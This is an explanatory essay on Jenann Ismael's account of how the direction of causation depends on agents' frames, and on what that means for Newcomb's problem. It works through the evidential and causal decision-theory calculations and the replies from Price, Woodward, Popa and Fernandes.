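# Jenann Ismael on how causes depend on us, and what follows for Newcomb's problem

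## What is Newcomb's problem, and why does it turn on what counts as a cause?

Jenann Ismael is a philosopher of physics who writes on causation, free will and the place of human agents in the world that physics describes. She holds that the direction from cause to effect comes from the standpoint of agents who deliberate, and is not part of the fundamental structure of the world. She also holds that causal claims are still about the world, so someone who finds out that smoking causes cancer learns about smoking and cancer, not about herself. *How do causes depend on us?* (Ismael 2015) is the main statement of this view. It appeared online in 2015 and in print in *Synthese* in 2016.

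The view might matter to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice that has divided philosophers for more than fifty years. One of the two standard answers relies on a judgement about what your choice can cause. If the direction of causation depends partly on the standpoint of the person choosing, perhaps that judgement does too.

Ismael's 2016 paper does not take up this question. Newcomb's problem appears nowhere in it, and neither does decision theory. The link comes from other work. Ismael and Price (2006), in *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, made it in a joint talk, and Huw Price, the decision theorist James Joyce and others have pursued related ideas separately. (Price is the philosopher whose causal perspectivalism, the view that the distinction between cause and effect reflects a deliberating agent's standpoint, Ismael's paper sets out to refine.)

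### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed it in print in 1969. You have two boxes in front of you, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing.

Yesterday a predictor studied you and predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted you would take both. You know all this, and you know that the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. You care only about money.

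| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers point to the record, in which about 99 of every 100 people who took one box got $1 million, and about 99 of every 100 who took both got $1,000. Two-boxers argue that taking both boxes (the bottom row of the table) pays $1,000 more in either column, and that nothing you do now will change which column you are in.

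Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the second argument with an example. A friend who wants you to do well has seen inside the opaque box. She will tell you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. So you know her advice before she gives it, and you could follow it even if she did not exist.

One-boxers reply by asking why two-boxers, if they are so clever, aren't rich. David Lewis, one of the founders of the causal approach, answered that the riches were "reserved for the irrational". Schwarz makes a comparison with air travel, where people in business class are richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich. On this view, one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they faced, and then passed up an extra $1,000. This doesn't persuade one-boxers, because the kind of box you face correlates so closely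 with the kind of chooser you are. Lewis thought the debate was hopelessly deadlocked.

### The two rules and their arithmetic

Each answer rests on a general rule for choosing. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would give you the best news about outcomes if you performed it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects.

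Both rules score an act by a weighted average. You list the states the world might be in, work out how good the act's outcome would be in each state, and weight each outcome by a probability. The rules differ over which probability to use. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets the two formulas side by side. With K for a state, A for an act and U for the value of an outcome, they come to this:

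EDT: value of A = Σ P(K | A) × U(A & K)

CDT: value of A = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

P(K | A) is the probability of the state given that you perform the act, so the act counts as evidence about the state. P(K) is the unconditional probability of the state, which is the same for every act. The second formula requires the states K to be causally independent of the act. In Lewis's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. Only two such hypotheses matter here, that the opaque box is full whatever you choose and that it is empty whatever you choose.

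We start with EDT and assume that a dollar is worth one unit of value. If you take only the opaque box, the probability that it is full is 0.99. If you take both boxes, that probability is 0.01.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing scores far higher. With these payoffs, the two scores are equal when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss for one-boxing to score higher.

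In causal decision theory (CDT), p is the probability that the opaque box is full. Your act doesn't change p, so its value is the same in the expected-value calculations for taking one box and taking both.

One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p, and the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

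### What CDT has to know beforehand

That calculation depends heavily on the condition on K. For example, a student deciding whether to study for an exam might reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. Her table has the same shape as the two-boxer's. Her reasoning is silly because studying affects whether she passes, so "pass" and "fail" are the wrong states to hold fixed while comparing her options.

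The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem if you divide the possibilities into "the predictor got it right" and "the predictor got it wrong", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in a second table. Nothing in that description is false. If the predictor is right, one box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,000; if it is wrong, one box pays nothing and two boxes pay $1,001,000. The probability that the predictor is right is 0.99 whatever you do. CDT's formula, which uses unconditional probabilities, then gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, exactly as EDT does.

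A causal decision theorist will object that these states are not allowed, and within the theory that is correct. If the box is full, taking both boxes makes the prediction wrong and taking only that one makes it right, so the predictor's success, unlike the contents of the box, depends causally on your act. But this objection is itself a causal judgement that the formula did not produce. Somebody has to sort the states into those an act can affect and those it can't before CDT can give any advice. The Stanford entry acknowledges that CDT relies on metaphysics for its account of causation.

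The advice depends on how we sort the states. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, point out that the prediction need not come before the choice. But the contents of the box must be causally independent of what you choose, or CDT and EDT will agree on how many boxes to take. Most two-boxers would defend this independence by saying that the predictor filled the box yesterday and that causes do not work backwards. Ismael's work bears on the problem because this defence relies on a claim about the direction of causation.

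EDT doesn't need an account of causation, which Schwarz counts as a point in its favour. Causal influence is a less clear notion than probabilistic independence, which has a precise definition. Bertrand Russell wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause" altogether.

### Mints, barometers and interventions

In a well-known 1979 reply to Russell, Nancy Cartwright argued that people need specifically causal information to tell strategies that work from strategies that don't. In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, Ismael illustrates the point with the example of bad breath. Smoking causes both bad breath and cancer, so the two tend to turn up in the same people. That correlation is useful for predicting cancer but not for preventing it. Handing out mints would improve people's breath without lowering the cancer rate, whereas abolishing smoking would lower it.

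Correlations alone don't reveal the difference between the two policies. To see it, you have to ask what would happen if someone changed one thing and let the consequences follow. Interventionism, a theory of causation built on that question, holds that causal claims are about what would happen under hypothetical interventions. An intervention changes a variable in a way that cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves other causal relations intact. Ismael traces the approach to Clark Glymour's group at Carnegie Mellon and, independently, to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* appeared in 2000. The philosopher James Woodward brought it to a wider philosophical audience in 2003. The mints are an intervention on breath because they break the usual link between smoking and how someone's breath smells, and they don't affect whether that person gets cancer.

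None of this requires human beings. Older "manipulability" theories explained causes as things a free agent could manipulate to bring about effects, and critics objected that this tied causation too closely to humans. Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*, shows why free action is the wrong criterion anyway. A barometer reading and a storm are correlated because air pressure causes both. Suppose an experimenter freely sets the barometer's dial by hand, but checks the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. The dial will still predict storms, although it causes none. The experiment needed the dial to be set independently of the air pressure, and a randomizing device would have done that better than the free experimenter did.

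Interventionism does not explain causation in terms of something more basic, because an intervention is itself causal, and Ismael accepts that no one can define it in non-causal terms. So we can't use the theory to sort states for CDT unless we already have some causal knowledge. People who have that knowledge can use the theory to ask which other variables would change if something set a given variable from outside.

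In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the state of your brain yesterday led both to the prediction and to your choice today, much as smoking leads both to bad breath and to cancer. *Decision theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes how to treat the choice as an intervention in models of Pearl's kind. You set the action surgically and leave the probabilities of the other nodes, including the prediction, as they were. On this treatment, one-boxing doesn't make you richer, just as freshening your breath with mints doesn't prevent cancer, so you should take both boxes. Ismael and Price note the same parallel in their talk, between Cartwright's argument and the standard case for causal decision theory (CDT).

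The parallel is imperfect. A woman who knows that she smokes learns nothing about her cancer risk from her own breath, so EDT would not recommend mints either. The philosopher Ellery Eells generalized this into a defence of EDT. He argued that if the common cause can affect your act only through your beliefs and desires, and you know what those are, then your act gives you no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT also favours taking two boxes. Critics answer that real choosers often lack that self-knowledge. Woodward's example also suggests a difficulty for causal decision theory, though neither he nor Ismael makes this point about Newcomb's problem. A chooser whose free decision still matches what the predictor read in her brain looks much like the experimenter who peeked at the air pressure, so we need an argument that she may treat her act as an intervention.

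### Inputs and outputs

To set up a causal model, a scientist picks out a piece of the world, such as a car engine, and treats the rest as background. Exogenous variables are inputs set from outside the model, and endogenous variables are those whose values the model works out from the inputs. The scientist also decides what to hold fixed, for instance that the engine stays in one piece.

Ismael uses the engine to show that whether a variable is exogenous or endogenous depends on the model, not on the parts themselves. When you study a piston by itself, its input is exogenous, and you vary it to see what the piston does. When you model the whole engine, the other parts determine that input, so it is endogenous. Neither model is mistaken, and a mechanic needs both because each answers questions that the other leaves open.

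Newcomb's problem allows a similar pair of models, though Ismael does not make this application herself. The predictor's model takes the state of your brain as input and gives your choice as output. When you deliberate, you use a model in which your choice is the input, and you ask what follows from each possible choice. Ismael says that we ordinarily treat our own actions as free variables in the models we use to decide how to act. She also takes from Pearl the stronger claim that the selection of inputs determines the direction of influence.

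## In what sense does Ismael think causes depend on us?

Ismael reaches this claim about inputs through one of Price's arguments. She agrees with him about why people came to think in causal terms, but not about what their causal claims mean.

### Creatures who remember the future

Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder. In our part of the universe it rises towards the future, so cream mixes into coffee and doesn't separate again. This rise, called the entropy gradient, explains why there are records of the past and not of the future. The basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so the gradient is a fact about how matter happens to be arranged in our part of the universe.

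Price imagines a region where the gradient runs the other way. Intelligent creatures there would remember what we call the future. When considering an action, they would hold our future fixed and ask what difference the action made to our past. Where we say "A causes B", they would say "B causes A". Price thinks such creatures might really exist, perhaps in a distant region or in our own far future, but his argument only needs them to be possible. If their view of causation would be as good as ours, then the direction of causation is a matter of perspective for us too. He compares "cause" and "effect" with "us" and "them", which change places depending on who is speaking.

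### Is "cause" like "near" or like "water"?

Ismael grants, for the sake of argument, that the creatures are physically possible. She uses "Causal Role" for the part that causal beliefs play in practical reasoning, where we use them to choose means to our ends. Relations from past to future fill that role for us, and relations from future to past fill it for the creatures. This leaves open whether those relations are causes.

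"Cause" might mean whatever fills the Causal Role for the agent in question. In that case causes do run backwards for the creatures, just as a town that is far from us can be near to them. Or "cause" might refer rigidly to whatever fills the role for us, in which case the creatures use the same word for a different concept. Price's definition is compatible with both readings. On his account B is an effect of A if doing A is a means of bringing about B "from an agent's perspective", and "an agent" could mean each agent in turn or human agents in general.

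Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where a different chemical, XYZ, looks and tastes like water and plays the part in people's lives that water plays in ours. Almost all philosophers responded that XYZ isn't water, whatever the people there call it. They did not conclude that "water" has always contained a hidden reference to the speaker. So the mere possibility of something else filling the Causal Role can't show that "cause" works like "near".

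Ismael tried Price's case on her classes and on friends who weren't philosophers. Most people who had no prior theory of causation had no strong intuition about it, and those who did disagreed with each other. She calls this a rough poll and reports no numbers, so it is weak evidence, but she doesn't rely on a majority verdict. She takes the disagreement as a sign that ordinary usage contains no rule for such cases.

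Her main argument is about what people must know to use a word. To use "near" properly, they must know that what counts as near depends on where the speaker is. Anyone who understands "foreigner" knows that Americans are foreigners in China and locals at home. But people use "cause" perfectly well without any such knowledge, and a newspaper headline announcing creatures for whom effects precede causes would baffle them. Everyone we talk to has the same orientation in time, so a hidden parameter for the speaker's viewpoint would serve no purpose in conversation. Ismael accepts that we might well start using "cause" with such a parameter if we ever had to talk to Price's creatures, but says this would be a new development in the concept.

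A reviewer asked why science couldn't correct common sense about the word "cause", as it did about simultaneity. Ismael answers that the meanings of words depend on what speakers think, unlike the structure of the world. She admits this presumes that facts about meaning are only as determinate as the norms competent speakers recognize. That presumption is in slight tension with Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which he took to show that "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry. She could reply that speakers already recognized a norm that "water" refers to whatever the stuff turned out to be.

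### Direction as a choice of inputs

If "cause" has no hidden parameter, causation must depend on us in some other way. Ismael thinks the direction of causation is frame-dependent, as simultaneity is in relativity. Two events can be simultaneous relative to one state of motion but not another, so simultaneity is well defined only once you give a frame of reference. Physicists learned this by studying the world rather than by analysing the meaning of "simultaneous", and you can arrange to meet someone at noon without knowing that simultaneity depends on a frame.

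She therefore has to say what the frames are and what underlying structure they are frames on. Nobody can derive a causal model from the laws of physics just by picking a direction of time, so although the laws are the obvious candidate for the structure, she takes both the structure and the frames from Pearl. The structure consists of relations of mutual dependence, which have no direction and cover hypothetical situations as well as actual ones. A frame is a choice of which variables to treat as exogenous, that is, as inputs. We usually choose earlier variables because we want to know what our actions will lead to, but formally we could choose later ones.

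Ismael gives no numerical example, but a simple equation shows the idea. Suppose y is always twice x, and currently x is 3 and y is 6. We can write the relation as y = 2x or x = y/2, and neither version has a direction until we choose which variable is the input.

| | Someone sets x to 5 | Someone sets y to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x is the input | y becomes 10 | x stays at 3 |
| y is the input | y stays at 6 | x becomes 5 |

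In the top row, x causes y, and setting y directly removes x's influence on y. In the bottom row, y causes x. Both models fit every pair of values anyone could record without interfering.

The equation is the same in both rows. Ismael uses the term "invariant content" for the content about the world that remains in a class of beliefs once we remove everything the viewer's frame contributes. The invariant content of a causal belief includes the undirected relation and the fact that one variable follows the other given a particular choice of input. Price's creatures could agree with us about all of it.

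Ismael compares frames to lenses. If everyone wore rose-coloured glasses, it would be common sense that the world was red. We can find out what our position in space contributes to our view by moving around, but we can't change our orientation in time, so we have to use physics and cognitive science to work out what it contributes.

### Between Woodward and Price

We can describe a choice of variables without mentioning people, and this matters to a dispute between Price and Woodward. Woodward complains that theories based on agency turn causal claims into claims partly about us. Ismael agrees that the truth conditions of a causal claim (what must be the case for it to be true) should not mention human beings.

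In Ismael's view, human beings belong in the pragmatics, the explanation of why we have causal concepts and what we do with them. To understand a corkscrew, you have to know how people open bottles, but a corkscrew doesn't describe people opening bottles. Similarly, our causal concepts suit creatures who remember the past and act on the future, but they aren't about those creatures. So she sides with Price on where causal thinking comes from and with Woodward on what makes causal claims true. Price (2014), however, replied in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* that the view he developed with Peter Menzies differs less from Woodward's than Woodward believes.

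In the paper's abstract, Ismael distinguishes pragmatic dependence on us from "implicit relativization", where context supplies a hidden parameter, and from indexicals, where the dependence comes from a visible word such as "here". She says that Price's insights fit pragmatic dependence best. Yet in the body of the paper she suggests reconstructing everyday causal claims as "implicitly relativized" to features of our viewpoint, which sounds like an option she has rejected. The two passages are consistent if she rejects a parameter whose value changes from speaker to speaker but accepts a single frame that we all share and don't need to mention.

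She also adopts a broader programme from Price, which he and Richard Corry call Republicanism. It explains a concept by describing its role in human life, whether or not anything in physics corresponds to it. Ismael thinks this may be a complete explanation of the value of a dollar or the beauty of a rainbow, where little remains once we remove the human contribution. With causation, a good deal remains, and she thinks it is worth describing. She reads Price as holding that all attempts to describe what remains are misguided, and calls this her most substantive disagreement with him.

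### Can any variable be the input?

The two rows of the table differ on what happens when someone sets y to 10, and in a real case we can find out which is right. Let x be the height of a flagpole and y the length of its shadow, at an hour when shadows are twice as long as the objects casting them. The example is Carl Hempel's, and Woodward (2022) discusses it in *Flagpoles anyone?* If you shorten the pole, the shadow changes, but if you put up a barrier that blocks the sun, the shadow changes and the pole doesn't. Anyone who treated the shadow as the input would wrongly predict that the pole would change too, whatever their interests were.

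We can often work out the direction of causation without interfering. In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward describe a rule of thumb for three variables. If X and Y are independent of each other but Z depends statistically on both, then X and Y are causes of Z. Across different poles and times of day, the height of a pole is independent of the angle of the sun, but the length of the shadow depends statistically on both. So we can infer that the shadow's length is the effect without using any facts about anyone's purposes.

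That rule needs a third variable. For two variables, researchers in machine learning assume that whatever determines the cause operates independently of whatever links the cause to its effect. They call this the principle of independent mechanisms. For example, a town's altitude affects its temperature, and people could build towns at different altitudes without changing how temperature falls with height. Given some further assumptions, about such things as the shape of the random variation in the data, the principle will hold in only one direction, and researchers infer that this is the causal one. Weinberger and colleagues report that such methods perform well above chance on pairs whose direction we already know. An exact equation like y = 2x has no random variation, so it makes the choice of which variable to treat as the input look freer than it usually is.

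Their example of the gas law partly supports Ismael's view. The law PV = kT relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and has no causal direction. If the gas is in a rigid box in a heat bath, the box fixes the volume and the bath fixes the temperature, so volume and temperature cause the pressure. As Ismael would expect, a direction appears only once something settles which variables are the inputs. But here the box and the bath settle it. Although a person may have chosen the apparatus, once it is in place, deciding to treat the pressure as an input won't make it one.

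These authors don't claim that causation consists in such patterns. Woodward does treat the patterns as support in the world for causal direction, and Elliott and Lange, in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, dispute that they are the basis of that direction. The objection to Ismael requires only that the world determines which choice of inputs gives correct predictions, which is less than Woodward claims.

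Williams (2022), in *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal*, also challenges Price's thought experiment, arguing that reversing time neither reverses causal relations nor leaves them as they were. He concludes that either a time-reversed world has no causal relations, or concepts developed in our world are not a reliable guide to them. One of his reasons is that time-reversed processes are unstable under intervention. In a reversed film of a breaking glass, the pieces come together only because every motion is exactly right, and nudging one piece would stop the glass from re-forming. Price could answer that the creatures in his thought experiment intervene in their own direction of time, in which the process is an ordinary breakage. The objection threatens Ismael's view less, because she already says that questions about how our causal notions apply in such places don't arise.

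### Ismael's later answer

In *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, Ismael (2023) repeats Pearl's claim that the choice of inputs determines the direction of causation, but now calls it "incomplete in a way that is misleading".

Her argument starts from the philosopher David Albert's account of entropy, which combines time-symmetric laws with a probability distribution over microscopic states and the "past hypothesis" that the universe was once in a state of very low entropy. If we hold fixed that beginning and the present large-scale state of the world, including records such as footprints and scars, together they settle, with overwhelming probability, everything in the past that has left a large-scale record. Pearl allows us to choose a later variable as the input, change it, and see whether the probabilities of earlier events change. They don't, because the low-entropy beginning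 and the present records already screen off the past, which means that the change adds no further information about it. The future has no matching condition, so the change can affect the probabilities of later events, as when walking across a beach leaves footprints.

The low-entropy beginning does not depend on us, so Ismael concludes that there is an objective asymmetry we can identify without mentioning agents. She locates it in the large-scale pattern of events, not in the relation between two events considered by themselves, and it disappears at the microscopic level.

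Ismael concedes that large-scale description depends on how we group microscopic states, and that a contrived grouping could, on paper, make the pattern run backwards. But in her view no creature could live by such a grouping. Anything that gathers information and acts on it uses energy, and she cites a model by Pete Evans, Gerard Milburn and Sally Shrapnel in which the internal arrow of any such agent lines up with the entropy gradient. She adds that agents exist because there is a gradient to exploit, as turbines exist because there are currents.

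In *Causation in a Physical World*, Ismael says that causes are "partly inside, partly outside" the head. Some writers put more of causation inside the agent than she does. According to *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, causal relations are just the learned settings of a physical learning machine.

Ismael can therefore reply that independence patterns can fix a causal direction without an agent and still not make it part of the fundamental structure of the world. Following Mathias Frisch, she treats the low-entropy beginning and the independence assumptions of causal modelling as different ways of describing the same contingent asymmetry. For instance, physicists since Boltzmann have assumed that the velocities of two gas molecules are independent just before they collide and correlated afterwards. In Price's region we would find the correlation before the collision and the independence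 after it, and the rule for three variables would point the other way.

The reply seems right, but it weakens the 2016 paper's claim that the direction comes from how we choose to represent events. Given the 2023 paper, anyone who wants to act successfully in our part of the universe has very little choice about how to represent them.

In *The practical arrow*, a comment on a different essay of Ismael's, Price argues that her physics explains how we affect the future but not why we can't affect the past in the same sense. An onlooker may be able to infer from a woman's choice of doughnut that she grew up in Berlin. Price asks why she shouldn't then choose that doughnut in order to have grown up there. He thinks the answer has to mention the woman's own temporal orientation as an agent.

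### Popa's defence of the agency view

One can also keep agents in the definition of causation and deny that this makes causal claims subjective. Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, argues that the truth of causal claims won't vary from person to person if it depends only on what all agents share. Everyone who deliberates divides the world into things to take as fixed and options to choose between. A "detached" agent can then ask whether X is a means to Y, ignoring whether she can bring X about herself. For example, an accountant who can't afford to cut her hours can still see that long hours are bad for her novel.

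Popa also argues that Woodward's account of causation still depends on agents, because it defines a direct cause relative to a set of variables that somebody has to choose. Two researchers who take different possibilities seriously may choose different sets, and X may be a direct cause of Y relative to one set but not the other.

This defence works well for human beings, who share an orientation in time, but it doesn't help with Price's creatures, whom Popa doesn't discuss. They too divide the world into what is fixed and what is open, but they put our future on the fixed side, so we can't use the shared structure of deliberation to decide whether A causes B or B causes A. The point about Woodward doesn't show that direction depends on us either, because choosing which variables to include is different from choosing which way influence runs between them. Ismael's account does better with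 the creatures, since they and we could accept the same invariant content and explain the disagreement by the difference in our frames.

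## Why can agents treat their own choices as open when someone else can predict them?

If causal thinking belongs to the standpoint of people who deliberate, something about deliberation has to explain it. Ismael and Price both look to a 1929 remark by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey asked what people mean when they say that the past is settled, since we can obviously learn about the past from present events. In a passage that Price quotes at length, he answers that my present choice is irrelevant to the past for me, while I am making it. Other people can treat it as a sign of what happened earlier, and so can I when I look back on it.

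Newcomb's problem, devised some thirty years later, shows how odd this is. A friend who watches you take only the opaque box can be almost certain that it is full. On Ramsey's view, you can't draw that conclusion while you are deciding, even if you know everything she knows about the predictor. He called a person's present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Your action has this status for you while you treat it as open and work out what would follow from it.

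### A judgement that is also an act

A judgement can usually be wrong because it is separate from the fact it is about. If you judge that it is raining, you are right or wrong depending on the weather. In their 2006 talk, Ismael and Price suggested that this separation disappears at the moment of choice. "This is what I do" is then both a judgement about the act and the act itself, so it makes itself true, and no earlier evidence constrains it. They compare an agent's beliefs to a map that she keeps updating. She can add other people's actions by gathering evidence, but she can add her own present action only by choosing it.

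Joyce wrote in 2004 that a rational agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do while she deliberates. Ismael and Price reply that if she may ignore it, it isn't evidence, and that it would be better to say she has none. Joyce also thought the agent could adjust at will the probability of her act given any state of the world. Ismael and Price answer that someone deciding whether to jump into a river can't freely adjust the probability that she jumps given that she is wet a moment later. This is the inverse of the conditional probability that she gets wet if she jumps, and she has to hold the latter fixed to know what she is choosing.

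So they limit Joyce's claim to states that are not effects of the act, whether or not the agent knows about them. Their slides don't spell out how this leads to Ramsey's claim, but Bayes' theorem supplies the step. With K for a past state and A for the act:

P(K | A) = P(K) × P(A | K) / P(A)

If the agent gives her act A the same probability whatever the past state K is, then P(A | K) equals P(A), and so P(K | A) equals P(K). She learns nothing about the past from her act. Her friend thinks the act is more likely given some past states than others, and so learns a good deal about the past from it.

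The trouble is that "not effects" takes for granted the causal distinction that Ismael and Price want to explain. They try to recover it from the map. To accept a law that Xs go with Ys is, on their account, to follow a rule for drawing the map: wherever you put an X, put a Y as well. Some of these rules fail when X is your own action. Fresh breath may go with a low risk of cancer, but a smoker who has just eaten a mint shouldn't add a low risk of cancer to her map. The rules that stay reliable for our own actions are the causal laws, and we find them by trying things out. You can discover whether you are driving a bus or a tram by turning the wheel, although you would be misled if hidden cables happened to pull the tram wherever you steered. (They close the talk by using this test to challenge people who think one-boxing is irrational.)

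Ismael and Price call causation an "essential indexical", a phrase they took from a 1979 paper by John Perry. In Perry's best-known example, a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, until he realizes that he is that person. No description of the culprit would have made him check his own trolley unless he also thought "that's me". We need the word "me" because we have to locate ourselves in the world to act in it, but we don't infer that the world contains an extra kind of fact for the word to describe. Ismael and Price think we need causal notions for a similar reason.

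This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper, where Ismael denies that "cause" works like "us" and "them". But most of the talk is about why agents need causal notions, and she still accepted that part in 2016. She seems to have given up only the suggestion that causal claims resemble indexical ones in meaning.

### Can you believe whatever you like about your own decision?

Ismael returned to the idea in "Decision and the Open Future", a book chapter from about 2011. In her abstract, on the web page *Determinism, Free Will*, she asks whether the image of an open future has any literal content. In the chapter, the self-confirming judgement is about the decision, whereas in the talk it was about the act. This is an improvement, because people often fail to do what they have decided to do, such as get up early. According to Fernandes's *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016), Ismael holds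 that believing "I decide to go" during deliberation is deciding to go, much as saying "I promise" is promising. Ismael writes in the chapter that evidence about the decision is irrelevant "because I cannot be wrong".

Joyce had defended nearly the same view in 2002, adding that the agent must believe her decision will cause the act. He called the result epistemic freedom, a term the philosopher David Velleman coined for a similar theory. An agent has it when she could believe any of several incompatible things about what she will decide without being wrong, even if her evidence strongly supports one of them. Joyce used it against Isaac Levi, who thought that someone who can predict her own choice has no options left to consider. For Joyce, you can be certain what you will decide and still have a real choice, which would allow for a committed two-boxer who knows what she is going to do.

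Fernandes thinks this lets agents believe things without regard to their evidence. Her example is a boy, Carlo, who has noticed that he gets whatever he believes he'll get for Christmas. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he comes to believe that he'll get a toy bear, the belief will be true, and he will then have good evidence for it. But he isn't justified in picking that belief now, when he has no more reason to expect a bear than a train. In the same way, a decision may be a justified belief once you have made it, even if you weren't justified in forming it.

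Fernandes also points out that ordinary predictions can be self-confirming in the same way. Suppose Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed, her partner tells her that she will decide to, and she believes him. On Joyce and Ismael's account, her belief counts as her decision, even though she formed it by trusting her partner. Fernandes suspects that their theory relies on an unexplained ability to form beliefs at will. She argues that if agents seem to themselves to have that ability, this already explains why they feel free, and the point about justification adds nothing.

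Her alternative is that deliberators feel free partly because they don't know what they will decide. In her dissertation, *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (2016), she states this as two conditions. An agent's beliefs must leave open how she will decide, but her decision must settle what she will do. The first condition is fairly mild. A woman who is 90% sure that she'll take one box can still deliberate about it, since taking both remains a serious possibility for her, but she could not deliberate if she became certain.

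Carlo's case seems to me a good objection to the claim that we may believe what we like about our decisions. It is a weaker objection to the more modest idea, which Fernandes can accept, that we don't normally learn what we are deciding by consulting evidence. In a later paper Ismael says that preferences guide the answer where evidence doesn't constrain it. That describes how people decide, but a preference for toy bears would not justify Carlo's belief either.

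### A question that a computer can't answer

In *The Open Universe*, Ismael imagines a computer that holds every fact anyone has been able to give it. Someone asks it, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa. The question is about an ordinary physical event, and a second computer could answer it correctly, as could the first computer at any other time.

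Ismael calls this interference. It arises when a fact cannot be fixed independently of the act of representing it. *Author Response to Commentaries* (Ismael 2024) distinguishes interference from ignorance and from disturbance. If a wall blocks your view, you are ignorant of something that is already there behind it. If you let air out of a tyre while checking its pressure, you disturb the pressure, but it had a definite value before you checked. The computer has no answer to find until it has displayed one.

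The same thing can also make the computer's answer correct. If someone asks it which word is about to appear on its screen, any word it displays will be right. Ismael thinks a person who asks herself what she will decide is in this position. To predict her action she has to predict her decision, and once she has decided, whatever she knew about how she was likely to decide adds nothing to the prediction. Mood, hunger and weakness of will can still affect what she does without affecting her decision, so how well her decision predicts her action depends on how reliably she does what she decides.

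Anyone who is deliberating can also defy a prediction about what they'll do. You might spend all night settling on the cautious option, then hear your partner say "I knew you'd do that", and do the opposite out of anger. Ismael thinks this ability explains why the future seems open to us in a way that a distant landscape doesn't, even if the laws of physics are deterministic.

### The device that does the opposite

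A simple machine can do what the angry partner did. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. You enter a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. The psychologist's version of the puzzle goes back to a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven, who thought it showed a limit on predicting human behaviour.

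Writing the device as an equation makes the problem plain, though Ismael doesn't do this. Let 0 stand for red and 1 for green, and let f(x) be the light that flashes when the prediction is x. A prediction x is correct only if f(x) = x, which makes x a fixed point of f.

| What the box does | Rule | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Flashes the opposite light | f(x) = 1 − x | None |
| Always flashes green | f(x) = 1 | Green |
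| Flashes the predicted light | f(x) = x | Red and green |

For the first box, the equation 1 − x = x gives x = ½, which doesn't correspond to either light. The third box is like a person making a decision, because whichever answer she gives will be right.

The first box raises a puzzle about determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of everything in the universe and could calculate the whole future. This intelligence ought to be able to predict what a box with two lights will do, yet the box will defeat any prediction the intelligence has to enter into it. Ismael replies that determinism doesn't guarantee that such an intelligence could exist inside the universe. However many past events it knew about, the laws would leave the future open unless it also knew that its list was complete, and nothing inside the universe could establish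 that. Relativity makes the reason even clearer, because tomorrow's events depend partly on influences from places nobody here could have observed today.

More information would not help the predictor. To predict the box, it must first predict its own prediction, and each time it does so it has to revise that prediction. If someone else enters a prediction and the predictor doesn't enter its own, the problem disappears, and it can predict the box as easily as any other machine.

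Newcomb's predictor hides its prediction in an opaque box, and it doesn't have to be perfect, so it doesn't need Laplace's complete list. So the fact that you can't predict your own decision is no reason to think the predictor is impossible. If both boxes were transparent, however, a contrary chooser could make any prediction wrong by taking both boxes if she saw the million and only the empty one if she didn't.

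Ismael makes a similar point about daily life. Her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, but that doesn't make her any less free. She adds that whether a prediction is right depends on what she does, not the other way round. Two-boxers can agree, since they deny only that their choice affects what is in the box.

### Watching yourself and acting

Price agrees with much of *The Open Universe* but thinks that a creature could represent itself, and even interfere with what it represents, without being an agent. He adapts the angels who watch over Berlin in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. In his version, each angel sits on one Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what she will do. The predictions sometimes unsettle her in ways the angel can't foresee, which can make the predictions wrong. The angel is then interfering with what it represents, but it doesn't want or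 choose anything. If a mind were related to its own body as the angel is to the Berliner, it would be watching itself without acting.

Price's other criticism is the one about the doughnut, and he offers his own solution. A woman who chose that doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin would choose it wherever she had grown up, so her choice would no longer be a sign of where she grew up. Her deliberation comes just before the choice, and it breaks the link between the choice and what came earlier, but not the links with what comes later. Price concludes that to explain why we can't affect the past, we have to mention that agents deliberate before they act.

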